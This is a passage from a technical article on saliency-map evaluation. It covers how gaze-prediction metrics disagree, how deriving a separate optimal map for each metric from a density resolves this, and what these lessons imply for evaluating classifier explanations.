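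Several studies from 2026 use easier tasks. In *Disentangling Hallucinations*, 200 people looked at maps of photos with at least two objects and said which object the model was focusing on. In *MorphoSHAP*, 43 people named an object after seeing a map and the parts of the photo it kept. In the study by Elisha and colleagues, 58 people matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates. They were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx and 58.5% and 34.3% of the time with two older methods; guessing would give 20%. These tasks test whether people can tell what an explanation is highlighting. In the first two, a map that outlined the right object would do well even if it had no connection to the classifier.

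In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether each map gave them enough information to understand the classifier's decision and whether it made them trust the answer. Higher trust is an improvement only if the answers are correct, and participants in the HIVE study believed two-thirds of the incorrect answers.

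## What the prediction of human gaze shows about metrics

Metrics for the older task of predicting human gaze disagreed even though eye trackers record where people looked. It is therefore doubtful that metrics for saliency maps disagree only because nobody has a true map of what a classifier used.

In a typical experiment, people look freely at a photo for a few seconds while a camera tracks their eyes. Each pause of the eyes on one spot is called a fixation. One standard dataset, MIT300, has 300 photos and the fixations of 39 people on each. A gaze model takes a photo and produces a gaze map, with high values where it predicts many fixations.

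### Eight metrics for one task

Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, analysed eight metrics. Seven came from the MIT Saliency Benchmark, a public leaderboard, and the eighth, information gain, was new at the time. Four of the eight use the fixations directly:

- AUC is the probability that a random fixated pixel has a higher value on the map than a random pixel of the photo. Guessing gives 0.5. Only the order of the values counts, so faint highlights in the wrong places cost little.
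- Shuffled AUC takes the second pixel from places where people looked in other photos. People tend to look at the middle of any photo, so a map that marks only the middle does well on AUC but gets about 0.5 here.
- Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the fixations. Unlike AUC, it drops when the map has many faint false highlights.
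- Information gain treats the map as a probability distribution and measures, in bits per fixation, how much better it predicts the fixations than a baseline such as a blob in the centre.

The other four blur the fixations into a smooth map, then compare the gaze map with it. Correlation (CC) treats missed places and false highlights alike. Similarity (SIM) scales both maps to add up to 1 and sums the smaller of the two values at each pixel, which penalises misses more than false highlights. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence becomes very large if the gaze map is close to zero where people looked. Earth mover's distance measures how far the gaze map's values would have to move to match the fixations, so it penalises a near miss less than a distant one.

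Bylinskii and colleagues also scored some simple predictions on MIT300. Lower is better for KL divergence, and higher is better for the rest.

| Prediction | AUC | Shuffled AUC | NSS | CC | SIM | KL | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's fixations | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.65 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 6.19 | −8.49 |
| Blob in the centre | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 1.24 | 0 |
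| Same value everywhere | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 2.09 | −1.24 |

One person's fixations score better than the blob in four of these columns and worse in the other three. By KL divergence and information gain, they score much worse than even a blank map, because a map of one person's gaze is almost zero over most of the photo, and other people sometimes look there. The map identifies the most popular places well but badly underestimates the probability that people look elsewhere. More photos wouldn't settle which prediction is better.

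Benchmarks need a metric to rank models by, and they have used different ones. According to *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (2018), the MIT benchmark used AUC and the SALICON benchmark used shuffled AUC.

### One model, several maps

In *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2018), Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge trace the confusion to treating a model and its map as the same thing. They define a model as a probability density, which gives the probability that a fixation lands on each pixel of a photo, and a metric as a rule for scoring a map against recorded fixations. For each metric, the model's map is the one that would score best on average if the model's density were true. They had already treated gaze models as probabilities in *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014), where they estimated that the best models of the time captured only a third of the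 explainable spatial information.

A grid of three cells shows why the maps must differ. Suppose the true density $p$ for a photo is 0.3 on the left, 0.5 in the centre and 0.2 on the right. Over all other photos, the shares $b$ are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, because people tend to look at the centre.

For NSS, let $z_i$ be the map's value in cell $i$ after rescaling. The expected score is $\sum_i p_i z_i$. Since the $z_i$ add up to zero, subtracting the average of $p$ changes nothing:

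$$\sum_i p_i z_i = \sum_i \left(p_i - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) z_i.$$

Rescaling also fixes the sum of the squares of the $z_i$, so the expected NSS is highest when the $z_i$ are proportional to $p_i - \tfrac{1}{3}$. Rescaling the density itself gives values with this property, −0.27, 1.34 and −1.07, and its expected NSS is $0.3(-0.27) + 0.5(1.34) + 0.2(-1.07) = 0.37$.

Shuffled AUC measures how often a map ranks a fixated cell, drawn from $p$, above a cell drawn from $b$. If the pair consists of the left and centre cells, the chance that the left one is the real fixation is proportional to $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$, compared with $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ for the centre. The left cell should therefore rank higher, although more people look at the centre. In general, cell $i$ should rank above cell $j$ when $p_i/b_i > p_j/b_j$, so the best map is the density divided by the centre bias, which gives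 3, 0.625 and 2 for the three cells.

The best map for SIM can be different again. If each photo has only one recorded fixation, without blurring, SIM is the map's value in the fixated cell after the map is scaled to sum to 1. The map with the highest expected SIM then puts all its weight on the cell most likely to be fixated.

| Map (left, centre, right) | NSS | Shuffled AUC | SIM, one fixation | Information gain |
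|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Density divided by centre bias (3, 0.625, 2) | −0.27 | 0.66 | 0.29 | −0.33 |
| Centre only (0, 1, 0) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 | −∞ |

All three maps come from perfect knowledge of where people look. The true density would still score 0.36 on shuffled AUC, which is worse than guessing.

Kümmerer and colleagues derive the best maps for seven metrics. The best map for AUC, NSS and information gain is the fixation density. For KL divergence, and approximately for CC, it is the density blurred in the same way as the fixations. The best map for SIM has no general formula, so they search for it numerically, and the result depends on the number of fixations. In one simulation using photos with 1,000 fixations each, a map made for one fixation per photo had a SIM score of 0.58, and a map made for 1,000 scored 0.92.

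### Rankings with the right map

Kümmerer and colleagues then compared six gaze models on 1,003 photos, each viewed by 15 people. Five of the models produced only maps, so they converted these to densities by rescaling the values and adding a centre bias. With the original maps, the models' ranking had varied greatly from metric to metric. With a separate map for each metric, the models ranked in the same order on all seven metrics, except that two models swapped places on SIM, where their scores differed by 0.0004.

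Converting the maps to densities wasn't enough by itself. When the density was used as the map for every metric, SalGAN beat DeepGaze II on CC, 0.749 to 0.733. With the blurred maps that suit CC, DeepGaze II won, 0.807 to 0.765. The ranking of the two models reversed in the same way on KL divergence and SIM.

This agreement was observed for six models, and the theory doesn't guarantee it. On the grid of three cells, suppose one model predicts (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) and another predicts (0.25, 0.45, 0.30). The first has the cells in the right order but is far too confident, while the second swaps left and right but has reasonable probabilities. Even when each model uses its best map for each metric, the first scores higher on AUC (0.60 to 0.57) and the second on information gain (0.30 to −1.22). Metrics can still rank models differently when the models are wrong in different ways, and we can then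 learn something about the models from the disagreement.

If a model's density is wrong, the map derived from it may also not be the best one. AIM, the weakest of the six models, scored slightly higher on NSS with the blurred map than with its density, because blurring happened to improve its predictions.

### How the benchmark works now

The *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark* (Kümmerer, Bylinskii and colleagues), the successor to the MIT benchmark, adopted this approach. It accepts either a density, from which it derives the best map for each metric, or a finished map, which it scores as it is. It doesn't report earth mover's distance, because nobody has a formula for the best map under that metric.

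Scores for finished maps can still conflict. On the MIT300 leaderboard, a map submitted in 2023 has one of the highest AUCs, 0.881, but an NSS of only 1.49. DeepGaze I, a much older model, has an AUC of 0.843 and an NSS of 1.72. The newer map probably ranks locations well but assigns them unsuitable values, which don't affect AUC. Without the density, it's hard to tell whether the model or just its map is at fault.

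The same model ranks first on every metric. In *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2025) trained a density model to give recorded fixations a high probability, without training it on the other metrics. In their full results, it scores better than every other listed model on all seven metrics and all three of the benchmark's photo collections.

Models trained on one gaze dataset lost about 40% of their information gain on another. Much of the loss came from differences between the datasets, such as how strongly people favoured the centre of the image and the size of the objects they looked at. A question about where people look is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the viewing conditions.

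The human density is also an estimate, since researchers record only a few fixations per person. On one dataset, the best model had an information gain of 1.07 bits per fixation, higher than the 0.87 estimated for predicting a new person's fixations from other people's. Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026), in *Raising the Ceiling*, raised this human estimate to 1.14 with a better way of turning fixations into a density. Part of the improvement came from mixing in the gaze model's own predictions, but they guarded against circularity by testing the result on people whose fixations they had left out.

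AUC, NSS and information gain score models on the fixations themselves, so a better estimate of the human fixation density changes only the ceiling. CC and KL divergence compare models with that density, so a new estimate can change which model scores best. *Moving Forward with Video Saliency* (2026) scores video gaze models by the probability they give to recorded fixations, and reports how much of the gap between the centre bias and the human estimate each model closes.

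### What carries over to classifiers

Gaze metrics are easy to apply to neural networks, but they then measure a form of plausibility, namely how closely the network's map resembles human gaze. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) uses five of them to compare a vision transformer's attention with human fixations, and *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) uses NSS in a similar way.

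The distinction between a model and its maps is more useful. In the earlier example of two seals, insertion and deletion favoured different orders, so even someone who knew everything about that classifier would need a separate ranking for each test. A map can score poorly on one test because it suits the other, just as the true gaze density scores poorly on shuffled AUC.

Saliency methods could therefore produce a separate map for each test. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) does this by searching separately for features that suffice for the model's prediction and for features whose removal lowers the model's confidence. It produces one explanation for each permitted size.

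Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why anyone who trusts a metric would use a method that doesn't maximise it. For each film review, they searched for the order of removing or inserting words that maximised the difference between a deletion score and an insertion score, keeping the 100 most promising partial orders at each step. Removing words in the final order lowered the classifier's score by 0.740 on average, compared with 0.682 for LIME, the best of five existing methods. The average shortfall during insertion was 0.020, compared with 0.033. The searched orders beat all five methods on both tests, so the tests may often conflict only mildly in practice.

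However, a gaze model can derive the ideal map from its density and still fail, because new fixations can prove the density wrong. A search like Zhou and Shah's can't fail in this way, because the search and the test both measure how the same classifier responds to edited inputs. Zhou and Shah acknowledge that nobody can check the result against the classifier's true reasoning.

### What could play the part of the density

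The nearest equivalent of the density would be a table of the class score for every combination of visible parts. For the toy classifier with parts A, B and C, the table has eight entries. These are enough to find the smallest sufficient region, the smallest destroying region, the best order for insertion or deletion, and the Shapley values.

The table also keeps information that a single map loses. The Shapley values are 0.45 for A, 0.45 for B and 0 for C both when the classifier needs only one of A and B and when it needs both. The table shows the difference, since A alone scores 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

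With $n$ parts, filling in the table takes $2^n$ runs of the classifier, although each run covers all the classes at once. At 1,000 runs a second, the time needed for one photo would be as follows.

| Parts | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | about a minute |
| 25 | 34 million | about 9 hours |
| 49 | 560 trillion | about 18,000 years |

A grid of 49 cells is no finer than many Grad-CAM maps. For a 224 × 224 photo, the number of combinations of individual pixels has more than 15,000 digits.

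To reduce computation, a tester could run the classifier on a random sample of combinations, fit a model that predicts the rest, and check the model on combinations not used to fit it, much as gaze researchers use new fixations. The tester could then compare approximations of the table without first choosing between sufficiency and destruction. But a random sample would contain few very small or very large regions, which matter most for both definitions, so the tester would still have to decide how often to draw each size.

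Unlike gaze data, the table contains no sampling noise when the replacement is fixed. But blacking out patches gives a different table from blurring them, and no recorded data show which is right. Gaze densities also vary with viewing time, but each describes where people really looked. The table, by contrast, includes outputs for images that may never occur in the classifier's normal use, such as a photo with half its patches blacked out.

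Sufficiency and destruction scores depend on how a classifier responds to partial inputs, which its predictions on complete inputs don't determine. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to raise both scores for a text classifier by changing its confidence on partial inputs, while its predictions on the original texts and the explanations stay the same. The new scores correctly reflect the altered classifier's responses. But they make the same words look like a better explanation of the same predictions, and no observation comparable to a human fixation could show whether the explanation is better.
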